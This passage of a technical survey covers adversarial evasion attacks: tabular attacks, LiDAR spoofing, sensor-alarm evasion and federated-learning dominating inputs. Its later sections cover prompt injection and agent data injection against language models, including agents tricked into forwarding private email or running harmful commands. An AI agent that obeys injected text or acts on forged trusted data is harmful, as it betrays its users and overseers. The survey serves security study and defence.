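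The comparison includes LowProFool, which ignores relationships between features, and CPGD, which uses penalties. It also includes the paper's own CAPGD, which adds repair, a second random starting point and an adaptive step size. The attacks altered only records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, and an invalid record counted as a failure. The table shows the ranges of accuracy across five types of neural network, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

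| Data | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 92.5–94.4% | 92.5–94.4% | 88.5–93.3% | 10.9–72.6% |
| Loan applications | 66.4–69.5% | 66.4–69.2% | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% |

LowProFool had almost no valid successes, lowering accuracy for only one of these 15 combinations of network and dataset, by 0.3 percentage points. The figures don't separate failures where the record was invalid from those where it was valid but the network classified it correctly. CAPGD did much better under the same rules, but it differs from CPGD in several ways, so repair alone may not explain the improvement.

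None of the three gradient attacks affected the botnet detectors, whose data had 360 rules linking features. Their failure doesn't show that the rules protect the model, because valid evasive records existed that these attacks couldn't find. Simonetto and colleagues combined CAPGD with MOEVA, a search method that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate records without using gradients. The combined attack, called CAA, in one case lowered accuracy by 96.1 points more than CAPGD alone, almost certainly on the botnet data.

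The search is slow. CAPGD runs 75 times as fast as MOEVA, so CAA tries CAPGD first. An earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), runs CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA from fastest to slowest and then checks that every penalty is exactly zero, which would rule out the record with 9,990 bytes. *TabularBench* (2024), which benchmarks the robustness of neural networks on tabular data, uses CAA as its attack.

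A record can pass all of these checks without representing a real attack. It may describe a network connection that no longer carries the malicious traffic, or a loan application that the applicant couldn't support with documents.

### The dispute over realism

Some researchers doubt that attackers use any of these methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. In one case study, of a commercial phishing detector, they found about 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the detector was uncertain about. Attackers had made these examples by simple methods such as cropping and blurring.

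That is about 2% of the uncertain cases, but it doesn't measure how often attackers try to evade the detector. A page that fooled the detector completely would not have been an uncertain case, so the sample probably misses the most successful attacks, including any sophisticated ones.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. An attack that works on the model alone may fail in the full system because another component filters the input first. Pierazzi's preprocessing constraint addresses this problem.

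The main reply is that worst-case tests are meant to bound what attackers nobody has seen yet could achieve. Past attacks show what was enough to beat past defences, and attackers may switch to stronger methods once cropping and blurring stop working. Pierazzi and colleagues likewise give their attacker full knowledge of the detector so that its security doesn't depend on secrecy. Their theorem also supports using feature-space tests to set such a bound.

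This is a good argument for worst-case testing, but many published tests don't provide such a bound. A valid bound requires the permitted changes to include everything the attacker can do. Phishers already crop and blur images, which can change many pixels by large amounts, so a test that allows only a tiny change to each pixel doesn't cover even these simple methods. The test also has to find the best attack within its limits, and on the botnet data CAPGD missed valid attacks that a slower search could find. A test that permits impossible records can still give a valid bound, but it may lead a defender to spend money defending against attacks that nobody can carry out.

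Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to account for the attacker's costs, which can fall quickly once someone automates an attack. Pierazzi and colleagues warn that criminals could offer evasion as a service, because the researchers' software needs only minutes per app and its users wouldn't have to understand how it works.

Scano and colleagues' tests on commercial antivirus products give some support to both sides. They submitted 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 products, and on average 27% of the products detected each app. DroidBreaker reduced this to 13% with at most 10 queries per app. But signing the apps again with a different certificate, which requires no knowledge of machine learning, reduced it to 22%, achieving more than a third of DroidBreaker's reduction.

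## When the attacker supplies one source and cannot see the others

The researchers who altered Android apps could see the whole app. Other attackers supply one part of an input and never see the rest. Someone who fires a laser at a self-driving car can add points to its laser scan but can't see what its cameras record. A company that provides half the data for a joint credit check doesn't see the bank's half.

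As in the FAIL model, the ability to read the rest of an input is separate from the ability to write to it. A person who sends network traffic can read the server's replies but can't choose them, while the company can neither read nor write the bank's data.

### What it is worth to see the rest

An attacker who sees the fixed part of an input, c, before choosing their content, p, never does worse on average than one who has to choose in advance. If S(p, c) is the probability that the attack succeeds, then

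average over c of [ max over p of S(p, c) ] ≥ max over p of [ average over c of S(p, c) ].

To see why, take any single p. For every c, the best content for that c does at least as well as p, so choosing the best content for each c also does at least as well on average. This includes the p that an attacker who cannot see the other sources would choose.

Suppose there are two equally likely fixed parts, c₁ and c₂, and the attacker has three possible contents:

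| Content | Success against c₁ | Success against c₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If only A and B exist, an attacker who sees the other sources always succeeds, while one who doesn't see them succeeds half the time, as with the stickers that work only by day or only by night. If C exists too, the attacker who doesn't see the other sources uses it and succeeds 70% of the time. Seeing the other sources therefore helps less when a good compromise is available, and it doesn't help at all if the same content is the best choice against every c.

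Partial information also helps. An attacker with a clue that identifies the fixed part correctly 80% of the time should use it to choose between A and B, and will succeed 80% of the time. If the clue is right only 60% of the time, C is better. An attacker with two attempts against the same c doesn't need a clue, because they can try A and then B.

### Universal perturbations

Assion and colleagues credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with the idea of a universal perturbation, a single change δ that works on many inputs. To compute one, the attacker collects sample inputs and looks for the δ that best serves their goal on average, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. They can use projected gradient descent with the gradient averaged over the samples. They can also go through the samples one at a time and, whenever the current δ fails, add the smallest change that makes δ work on that sample, then shrink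 δ if it exceeds the limit.

A change chosen for its average effect across several samples is weaker when a feature raises the wrong class's score on some samples and lowers it on others. Suppose an attacker can move two features by up to 0.1 each. On one sample, the score rises by 1 per unit of the first feature and by 0.5 per unit of the second. On another, it falls by 1 per unit of the first feature and rises by 0.5 per unit of the second. A change fitted to either sample alone raises that sample's score by 0.15. A single change for both raises the average score by at most 0.05, because the effects of the first feature cancel out.

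A universal perturbation covers the whole input, while an attacker who supplies one source controls only part of it. They can fit their content to that part, but it has to work with whatever the other sources provide.

### Lasers aimed at a car's LiDAR

LiDAR sensors measure distance by firing laser pulses in known directions and timing the reflections. Each reflection gives a point in three dimensions, and the points together form a point cloud. An attacker can fire their own pulses at the sensor so that it records false reflections. A pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds later than the real reflection places the point 1.5 metres further away. The attacker controls the timing but not the direction, so they can move a point only along the sensor's beam.

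Researchers have to measure how many LiDAR points an attacker can inject, because the limit is physical. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) injected about 100 points, 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8°. A real car can produce as many as a thousand points. Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, detected no obstacle when the researchers replayed recorded pulses at 100 different angles, or when they then tried 100 random shapes.

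They then used full knowledge of Apollo's detector to decide how to rotate, shift and stretch the injected points. They started the search from many positions because ordinary gradient methods often got stuck. With 60 points, they produced a fake obstacle just ahead of the car in about 75% of attempts. They added the points to 300 recorded scans and did not attack a moving car.

The fixed part of the input helped the attacker here. In one case, Apollo grouped 20 injected points with genuine reflections from the road and reported an obstacle made up of 283 points.

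Cao and colleagues also tested how much the attacker needs to see. They took patterns that had worked on one scan and added them to the next 15 scans, which cover about 1.5 seconds. The patterns still worked more than 75% of the time on average, so an attacker at the roadside wouldn't have to recompute the pattern for every scan. The scene changes little in 1.5 seconds, however, so the test doesn't show whether a pattern would work on a different road.

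#### When the limit moved

*Adversarial Sensor Attack* required knowledge of the detector. A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented an attack that worked without it. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) showed that equipment had limited earlier attacks. By focusing the laser better and timing it more precisely, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80° into the same model of LiDAR that Cao and colleagues had used.

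Faking a car just ahead takes about 2,000 points across 15°. An attacker with the newer equipment can therefore fake a whole car without finding a weakness in the detector. Sato and colleagues warn that this can defeat defences that rely on fake objects looking different from real ones, such as the defence in the 2020 paper. A threat model that fixed the budget at 60 or 200 points would have been out of date within a few years.

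#### Sensors with unpredictable timing

To put a point in a chosen place, the attacker has to know when the LiDAR will fire. Older models fire on a fixed schedule, so the attacker can detect a few pulses and predict the rest. Many newer models vary the timing, mainly to avoid interference from other LiDARs. One model, the XT32, instead appears to send pulses in pairs and to accept only reflections with the right interval between them, a technique called pulse fingerprinting.

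Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven models and could create a shape of their choosing only on the oldest. They then simulated the effect of random timing on five detectors trained on the same data. The attacker made the detector report a fake car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but average success fell to between 16% and 34% when it was added.

The protection depended heavily on the detector's training data. Two versions of one of the five detectors, each trained on a different dataset, still reported the fake car in 90% and 100% of cases. These versions recognised a car from as few as 10 scattered points, so the attacker's inability to place the points accurately hardly mattered. The exact rates may also differ on real devices, because the simulation's distance errors are about twice what the measured timings imply under the paper's conversion formula.

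Random timing is less useful against an attacker who wants to hide a real object. Sato and colleagues fired pulses faster than the LiDAR fires its own, so that one arrived during every measurement. The attacker doesn't need to know the LiDAR's timing because the same stream of pulses works against almost any timing. The pulses scatter the real points to random distances. In a test with real vehicles, Apollo's detector missed all five cars in front of the sensor for more than 10 seconds.

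In simulation, random timing reduced the success of this attack by 35% on average. Pulse fingerprinting reduced it by 63%, because the roughly 100 false points it let through at random were too few to erase a car. They were still enough to be detected as one, so fingerprinting reduced the success of attacks that add fake cars by only 3%.

This advantage may not last. The project page *real av lidar attack* describes a later version of the attack that uses some knowledge of the target LiDAR and removes more than 96% of the points within the attacked angles despite fingerprinting. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes existing countermeasures as inadequate because the attack leaves a point cloud close to random noise. It proposes rebuilding the scene from the full light signal that reaches the sensor, before the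 sensor reduces that signal to points.

### Whether the other sources protect the system

A car also has cameras, radar and other sensors that the laser doesn't affect. Cao and colleagues suggest combining them to detect attacks, but point out that this requires most of the sensors to work correctly.

The effect of an attack also depends on how the system combines its sources. Suppose three sensors each measure a distance of 20 metres and an attacker changes one reading to 80. The average rises to 40, while the median stays at 20. A neural network that learns to combine its sources lacks the median's protection and may rely mostly on the source under attack. When Lu and colleagues put their patch in view of a robot's external camera, the robot failed every time, even though its wrist camera had a clean view.

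A separate consistency check can use the untouched source more directly. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that estimate a vehicle's position by matching successive LiDAR scans. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in cities and indoors, where scans contain plenty of real detail to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* works there too because it changes the injected points over time to exploit the matching process. The paper's defence compares the estimated position with data from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure its motion without any outside signal. Nagata and colleagues report that this defence detects the attack accurately and corrects much of the position error.

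The inertial sensors are useful because a laser can't reach them. But their errors accumulate, so the check has to allow some disagreement, and an attacker might be able to shift the estimated position slowly enough to stay within that allowance.

#### Compromised sensors in an industrial plant

The same problem arises in a plant where an attacker has taken over some of the sensors. Suppose a tank has meters for inflow and outflow and a sensor for its level. The control system raises an alarm if the change in the reported level over any minute differs by 10 litres or more from the change the flow meters imply. The attacker controls only the level sensor and wants to hide that the tank is about to overflow.

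If the tank gains 120 litres a minute, the attacker can't report a constant level without setting off an alarm. But if they can read the flow meters, they can understate the rise by just under 10 litres every minute. After an hour, the tank holds almost 600 litres more than reported, and no alarm has sounded. A system that also compared running totals would catch this.

Now suppose the attacker can't see any current readings and replays a recording from a day when the tank gained 120 litres every minute. If today's gain per minute varies evenly between 100 and 140 litres, the replayed readings are off by more than 10 litres about half the time, and the alarm goes off almost at once. The fixed sensors limit both attackers, but they limit the one who can't see current readings much more.

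The attacker may not need to read the meters to get this information. If the compromised sensor still gives them the true level, they can work out the net flow from how fast the level rises. The relationship between the sensors that lets the defender check one against another also lets the attacker infer readings they can't see.

### Joint predictions from several organisations

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different information about the same people make joint predictions without pooling their data. Each organisation runs its own model on its part of a person's record and sends the resulting numbers, called an embedding, to a coordinator. The coordinator's model combines the embeddings into a prediction.

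Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, looked for what they call adversarial dominating inputs, which let one party determine the joint prediction regardless of what the others supply. A finance company could use one to get a customer a high credit score despite poor records at the bank. If the parties are paid according to how much their data contributed, the company would also collect most of the payment.

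Dominating inputs exist in logistic regression because the model adds up the parties' contributions and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the bank's data contributes between −3 and 3. If the attacker's data contributes 10, the total is at least 7, and the probability of a high score is above 99.9% whatever the bank's records contain. But if the rules on valid data cap the attacker's contribution at 2, the bank's data can still outweigh it. Pang and colleagues prove that dominating inputs also exist for a common type of neural network, both when the attacker can choose any values and when the changes are bounded.

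#### How the attack works without the other party's data

Pang and colleagues count an input as dominating if it produces the attacker's chosen answer with at least 95% of the other party's test records. To find one, the attacker needs some idea of what those records look like. They might persuade a few customers to submit known data to the bank and share it with them. The search then goes as follows:

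1. Start from one of the attacker's own records.
2. Pair it with one of the known bank records and find a change that moves the joint prediction towards the chosen answer and makes it less sensitive to the bank's data.
3. Add this change to the attacker's record, keeping the total within the normal variation of each feature.
4. Repeat with the next bank record until the input dominates or the search reaches its limit.

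The attacker can't inspect the bank's model, so they estimate the gradient from how the joint prediction responds to small changes in the known records.

The table shows the share of the attacker's records that Pang and colleagues turned into dominating inputs, first using 20 of the other party's records and then using 20 random records generated from each feature's range.

| Dataset | What the attacker supplies | With real records | With made-up records |
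|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | Image features, while the other party has text | 40.0% | 14.9% |
| Credit | 13 of 23 features | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| Vehicle | 9 of 18 features | 87.1% | 57.2% |
| MNIST digits | Left half of each image | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Features from the left half of each image | 91.3% | 69.3% |

Knowing what the other party's data typically looks like more than doubled the success rate on two datasets and made no difference on Credit. The attack also achieved less on Credit than its success rate suggests, because 25% of ordinary records dominated the prediction before any attack.

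Preparing for many possible fixed parts matters much more. With full access to the models, Pang and colleagues turned an average of 58.79% of records into dominating inputs across six datasets. When they designed each change for a single record from the other party, only 3.44% of the results dominated, fewer than the 10.63% for random inputs. They made the single-record changes with a simple one-step method, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap, but there is no reason to expect a change fitted to one record to work with others.

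Universal perturbations didn't solve the problem either. On the MNIST digits, they fooled the model about 90% of the time, but when the attacker applied them to its own half of the images, none of the resulting inputs dominated 95% of the other party's records. Universal perturbations are usually designed to cause any wrong answer, whereas a dominating input has to produce one particular answer, so the comparison favours dominating inputs.

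#### Defending a joint model

Training on ordinary adversarial examples did little to stop dominating inputs. Across the five datasets that Pang and colleagues tested, the attacker's success rate changed by less than two percentage points on three, fell by about eight points on one and rose by about eight on another.

Training on the dominating inputs worked better against those already found, neutralising 64.2% of them on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10 with little effect on accuracy. However, it works by giving the honest party's data more influence. Pang and colleagues point out that if that party later turns malicious or is compromised, it will be better placed to dominate the others.

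#### Repeated attempts as a substitute for sight

An attacker may also intercept the embeddings an organisation sends to the coordinator and alter them. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can do this to a limited number of organisations at a time. The attacker doesn't know the coordinator's model or the other embeddings, and sees only the resulting prediction. Each change must also be small enough to get past a simple anomaly detector.

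The system lets participants repeat a query about the same record, in case a transmission fails. The other organisations' data stays the same each time, so the attacker can fit their change to that data without seeing it. They add random noise to the embedding several times, see which versions bring the prediction closer to the one they want, and adjust the embedding in that direction. If the system allowed 2,000 queries per record and the attacker used 100 to estimate each step, they could take 20 steps.

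The attacker also has to decide which organisations to target. An attacker who can corrupt three of 20 organisations has 1,140 combinations to choose from. Yao and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of many slot machines by playing them. Their method keeps a running estimate of how well each combination works and concentrates on those whose best results so far suggest that they could still beat the current best combination. They report that the method found the best combination faster than the alternatives they tested.

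How much each attempt reveals depends on what the system returns. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022) distinguishes between attackers who know the model's probabilities for some records and attackers who know labels. Each attempt would reveal less if the coordinator returned only the final label. If the coordinator also blocked repeated queries on the same record, the attacker could not fit a change to that record, but could still use the results from many records to find a change that works on average.

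## When injected text reaches a language model

In a joint credit model, each organisation's numbers arrive in a fixed place, so the coordinator's model can't confuse the finance company's data with the bank's. A large language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web pages or emails the software has fetched as one sequence of text, and has to infer which part is which. An attacker who can write to only one part can exploit the model's errors in telling them apart.

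Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, write the input as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩,

where s is the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, u is the user's message and d is outside data. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the model follows in place of the developer's or the user's instructions. The attack is direct if the attacker is the user and writes to u. It is indirect if the attacker writes only to part of d, while s and u stay fixed.

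The attacker in a jailbreak is also usually the user, but wants the model to produce something its safety training taught it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define a jailbreak by its target rather than by who writes the text. A user who gets a translation tool to write computer code has carried out a direct prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because only the developer's rules forbid writing code.

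### What carries over from classical evasion

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls only part of the model's input, just as a sticker on a road sign changes only part of the image. The attacker usually can't see the user's request. Often they can only add text, and a form field or product review may limit its length. If they can test their text on the target, each query costs money and may attract attention.

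Even with a length limit, the attacker has a vast number of texts to choose from. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who can add only 50 of them has (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible texts. As with a patch, the new content can normally differ from the original by any amount.

Good words added to a spam email lower its score, but the filter can't follow them as instructions the way a language model can follow injected text. The attacker's goal may also be an action, such as a bank transfer, instead of a wrong label. Whether the transfer goes through depends on more than the model, because other software may check permissions or ask a person to approve it.

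### Models that choose from a fixed list

An attack on a decision model is the closest match to classical evasion. A decision model takes evidence, a question and a list of permitted answers, then returns one answer and a probability for every answer on the list. A company might use one to send customer complaints to the right department. The model can't write text, so the worst an attacker can do is make it pick the wrong answer.

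In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested seven decision models on 240 records from 16 tasks. The attacker can append text to one field, such as the complaint, but can't change the rest of the record, the question or the answers. They treated each record's wrong answers as separate targets, giving 990 record-target pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote candidate texts, and a search combined and revised them based on how the target's probabilities changed, using at most 256 queries.

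The two middle columns of the table give the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen answer, counting only records that the model got right before the attack. The last column gives the share of those records on which the search could produce every wrong answer, using a different text for each.

| Model | Correct before the attack | Success with fixed texts | Success with search | Every wrong answer reachable |
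|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The median successful attack took between 17 and 72 queries, depending on the model. Failed searches had generally stalled before using up their queries, so a failure doesn't show that a record is safe. Accuracy without an attack didn't predict robustness well, since clef and gpt-6-luna were about equally accurate but differed by 19 percentage points under attack.

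The last column depends heavily on the number of permitted answers. With two, the attacker has to reach only one wrong answer. Where there were at least five wrong answers, the search could reach every wrong answer on 66 of 103 records for gpt-6-luna, but on only 2 of 105 for Jev 1.14.

#### Claims work better than commands

Injected text can succeed even if the model doesn't treat it as an instruction. A fixed text that told gpt-6-luna which answer to give worked 1.2% of the time. When Birur and colleagues added a false record of an earlier decision to the same command, the success rate rose to 68.2%. About half of the texts that succeeded in the search against gpt-6-luna and the two Jev models contained no command. Birur and colleagues suggest that decision models are built to use records containing genuine reviews and earlier decisions, so training them to resist commands doesn't make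 them resist false claims.

An attack's success also depends on the rest of the record. On three tasks where the complaint or contract clause largely settles the answer, the attacks on Jev succeeded only 3% to 9% of the time. When the task was to work out from a bug report which file a programmer had changed, they succeeded at least 83% of the time on every model. Injected text that names a plausible file doesn't contradict anything in the report. It's also less clear that relying on it is a mistake, since a real bug report might well name the file.

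#### Confidence and interface

Operators often accept an answer automatically if its probability is high enough and send the rest to a person. With a threshold of 0.85, this worked fairly well for four of the models. The attacker could turn no more than 4.9% of their confident decisions into wrong answers that were also above the threshold. The figure was about 20% for decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and almost 90% for GLiNER2.5. The search stopped as soon as the model gave the wrong answer, and was not designed to raise the model's confidence in that answer. An attacker who aimed for high confidence, as Biggio and Roli advise, might get more wrong answers past the threshold. Failed attacks often pushed the correct answer's probability below the threshold, so an attacker could also overload the reviewers.

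Birur and colleagues also attacked gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface, where success fell from the decision interface's 88.2% to 76.5%, or to 59.9% when the model reasoned at length first. The chat interface didn't return probabilities, so the attacker had to estimate them by asking nine times. The interfaces also differ in other ways, and the study can't show which difference caused the drop. Texts designed for the decision interface worked only 28.0% of the time in chat, so a test that reused them would have made the chat interface look much safer than it was.

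### Keeping the true answer the same

If an attacker changes a complaint about a stolen card into one about a late parcel, the model is right to send it to a different department. An attack therefore has to leave the true answer unchanged. *S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit constraint. Its attacker can add a passage of limited length before or after the text in one untrusted field, but must keep the original text word for word and must not change the true answer. Software can check the passage's length and whether the original text is intact, but checking the true answer takes judgement, so Wang and colleagues audited it separately.

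The last condition serves the same purpose as a small norm for images, but it is harder to apply to evidence. One of Wang and colleagues' methods adds a false security alert so that the system escalates a harmless case. A person who saw the alert and escalated would have been deceived, but would not have misjudged the evidence in front of them. Wang and colleagues count the escalation as an error because they determine the true answer from trusted facts alone. The model can avoid the error only if it can tell which facts are trusted.

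Their attacker first practises on 50 tasks from each benchmark and keeps a library of the approaches that worked. For a new task, the attacker writes one passage based on the library, without querying the target about that task. These passages changed Jev 1.14's decisions on an average of 71.99% of records across four benchmarks. Replacing the misleading evidence in the passages with explicit commands reduced the success rate from 70.5% to 39.0% on one benchmark and from 65.1% to 43.1% on another, which fits the finding that claims work better than commands.

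The attack succeeded on at most 4% of records against Qwen-3.8-flash, a text-generating model. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is specific to decision models. However, the chat results for gpt-6-luna show that not all text-generating models resist such attacks.

### Four ways to reach the same decision

An attacker might also be able to write to other parts of a decision model's input. Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, compared four of these parts on Laya, an open decision model, using 566 synthetic records. They tested the same fixed edits on the released model and on a version they had trained further on 2,818 examples, 109 of which contained injections. The rates below are shares of the records the model got right before the attack.

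| Channel | Change | What counts as success | Released model | Further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Add a command | Attacker's answer wins | 59.3% | 36.3% |
| Text | Add a claim that others have confirmed the answer | Attacker's answer wins | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Answer description | Add a sentence to the description of one answer | Attacker's answer wins | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| List of answers | Add an extra answer | Extra answer wins | 14.7–18.7% | 4.7–11.8% |
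| Characters | Replace characters or insert invisible ones | Correct answer lost | 36.2% | 34.9% |

Access to the answer descriptions, where a developer would explain what each answer means, was nearly useless to the attacker. The names of the answers mattered much more. With the released model, a command that didn't name an answer worked 5% of the time, while a casual mention of an answer's name worked 40% of the time. Even a sentence denying that the answer was correct worked 32% of the time. Injecting an answer's name is therefore closer to a good-word attack than to giving the model orders. However, adding more good words strengthens a good-word attack, whereas repeating a sentence eight times here lowered its success from 51% to 44%.

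After further training, the denial worked only 3% of the time, but commands and false claims still worked more than a third of the time.

The character edits are meant to change the model's correct answer to any wrong one, so their rates shouldn't be compared directly with the others. They also change the original text instead of adding to it, so Wang and colleagues' rule would exclude most of them.

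### Why the success rates cannot be compared

Birur and colleagues' attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time against Jev 1.14, and Wang and colleagues' succeeded 71.99% of the time. The two attackers had different goals, permissions and budgets, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the second method is better.

| | Birur and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted text | Added at the end, may state the wanted answer | Added before or after, with a length limit and the true answer preserved |
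| Goal | One chosen wrong answer | Usually any wrong answer |
| Queries about the attacked record | Up to 256 | None, after practice on other tasks |
| Success as a share of | Attacks on records the model first got right | All records |

The success rate of the same attack on the same model depends on what is counted. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 records right, each record has five wrong answers, and the attacker can make the model give exactly one of them on 40 of those 80 records. The attack succeeds on 40% of all records and on 50% of those the model first got right. If each wrong answer on the 80 records counts as a separate target, it succeeds on 40 of 400 attempts, or 10%.

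The choice of denominator noticeably changes the published rates. Wang and colleagues' 70.5% on one benchmark is a share of all records, but Jev 1.14 got only 89% of those records right to begin with. As a share of the records it got right, the rate is 79%.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Khan and Akhil P put a filter in front of their further-trained model and tried 34 different added texts on each record. The average text succeeded 18% of the time, but an attacker who could pick the best of the 34 for each record succeeded 84%.

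The same attack can have very different success rates in different tests. Birur and colleagues report that JevOut, an attack that adds natural-sounding sentences, originally succeeded 61% to 73% of the time. When Wang and colleagues ran it against Jev 1.14 on their own benchmarks, it succeeded 12% to 24% of the time with their main setup. DH-72, which searches over injection templates, succeeded on 95.7% of records in one of these benchmarks and 14.0% in another. A fair comparison of two attacks needs the same model, records, permitted changes, query limit and definition of success.

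### When the model can act

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, run programs or send money. It chooses a tool, receives the result as more text and decides what to do next. Any result can therefore contain an attacker's text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023), an early paper, helped establish the threat by showing that instructions hidden in outside content could control applications built on language models.

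In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested an agent program called OpenClaw with real email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts they had set up for the purpose. The attacker had one of several goals, such as forwarding a summary of private emails or transferring cryptocurrency. They counted an attack as successful only if the injected text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. They ran the same 169 attacks against each of five language models.

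| Where the attacker wrote | Attacks per model | Success rate across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50–100% |
| Local document | 50 | 0–50% |
| Email | 50 | 2–20% |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0–20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7–29.6% |

The group chat result has more to do with OpenClaw than with the models. OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as user messages, but labelled most other outside content as tool output. In the notation above, the software moved the attacker's text from d to u. The models then followed it as they would a real request, and choosing a more robust model made no difference.

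The overall success rates depend on how many attacks of each kind the test includes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, with 18 of 169 attacks succeeding (10.7%). Fifteen of the 18 came through group chat, and without those the rate would be 3 of 154, or about 2%. The attack texts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could revise them after each failure might do better.

A wrong decision doesn't always lead to a harmful action. Wang and colleagues attacked two systems that paired a decision model with a text-generating model. In one, the decision model chose which tool to use and the text-generating model filled in the details. The attack changed 58.7% of the choices but caused a violation in only 24.0% of tasks, partly because the text-generating model often refused to fill in unauthorised details. In the other system, the decision model approved or blocked proposed actions. There,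 the attack changed 45.3% of the decisions and caused a violation in 17.3% of tasks.

### When false data passes for trusted data

An attacker can misuse an agent without giving it instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides outside data into a trusted part T and an untrusted part U. In an email, the sender's address belongs to T because the mail service supplies it, while the body belongs to U because the sender writes it. The attacker can add text *a* only to U.

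If I stands for the instructions and + for adding text, a successful instruction injection makes the model behave as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + a) ≈ LLM(I + a, T, U).

In an agent data injection, the model behaves as if the text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + a) ≈ LLM(I, T + a, U).

For example, the body of one email might contain text that the model mistakes for a second email from the user's colleague. The agent still does what the user asked, but relies on a message the colleague never sent.

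A language model differs most from the classifiers in earlier sections in how it locates the fields of its input. A mask fixes certain features, and a classifier always finds each feature in the same place. The attacker's email leaves the real sender's address unchanged, so the mask still holds for the data itself. But the language model infers where each field ends from punctuation and layout, which the attacker can imitate. Conventional software guards against this by marking special characters in untrusted text so that a parser treats them as ordinary characters. Choi and colleagues found that a language model may still read the marked characters as the end of a field.

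Across six models, these attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time with JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33.3% to 100% of the time with web page data. Choi and colleagues also demonstrated them on real products, getting web agents to click on elements the attacker chose and coding agents to run harmful commands because a comment seemed to come from a project's maintainer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

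Advanced defences that reduced the success rate of instruction injection to between 0.0% and 0.7% still let through up to 50.0% of data injections. These defences are designed to stop outside text from acting as an instruction, but the forged email can work without acting as one. The false records that misled decision models exploit a similar weakness.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

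The simplest defence is to remove suspicious sentences before the model receives them. Khan and Akhil P designed such a filter using some kinds of attack. On their further-trained model, it reduced the success of those kinds of injected sentence by 72%, but reduced the success of new kinds by only 27%. Training Laya on attacked examples worked better, lowering the success of new kinds from 33% to 3% with little measurable effect on accuracy. An attacker who could pick the best of many texts still succeeded 58% of the time, and the training did little against character edits.

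Other defences train or design the model to treat instructions and data differently. SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction. ISE and ASIDE change its architecture so that it processes the two kinds of text separately. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the input.

#### The cost in ignored content

A defended model may resist an injection because it treats the text as data or because it ignores the text. The difference matters when a user asks for a translation of an email that says "Please send the form by Friday". The translation should include the request, even though the model shouldn't act on it.

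Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, distinguished these cases by inserting questions into documents so that a model's output would show whether it had followed, processed or ignored them. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a document, and the inserted question asks which state another university is in. A model that names the state has followed the question, one that adds the university to its list has processed the question as data, and one that does neither has ignored it.

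The table shows the results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,168 such documents. The rows don't add up to 100% because an output can both follow and process the question, or do none of the three.

| Defence | Followed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
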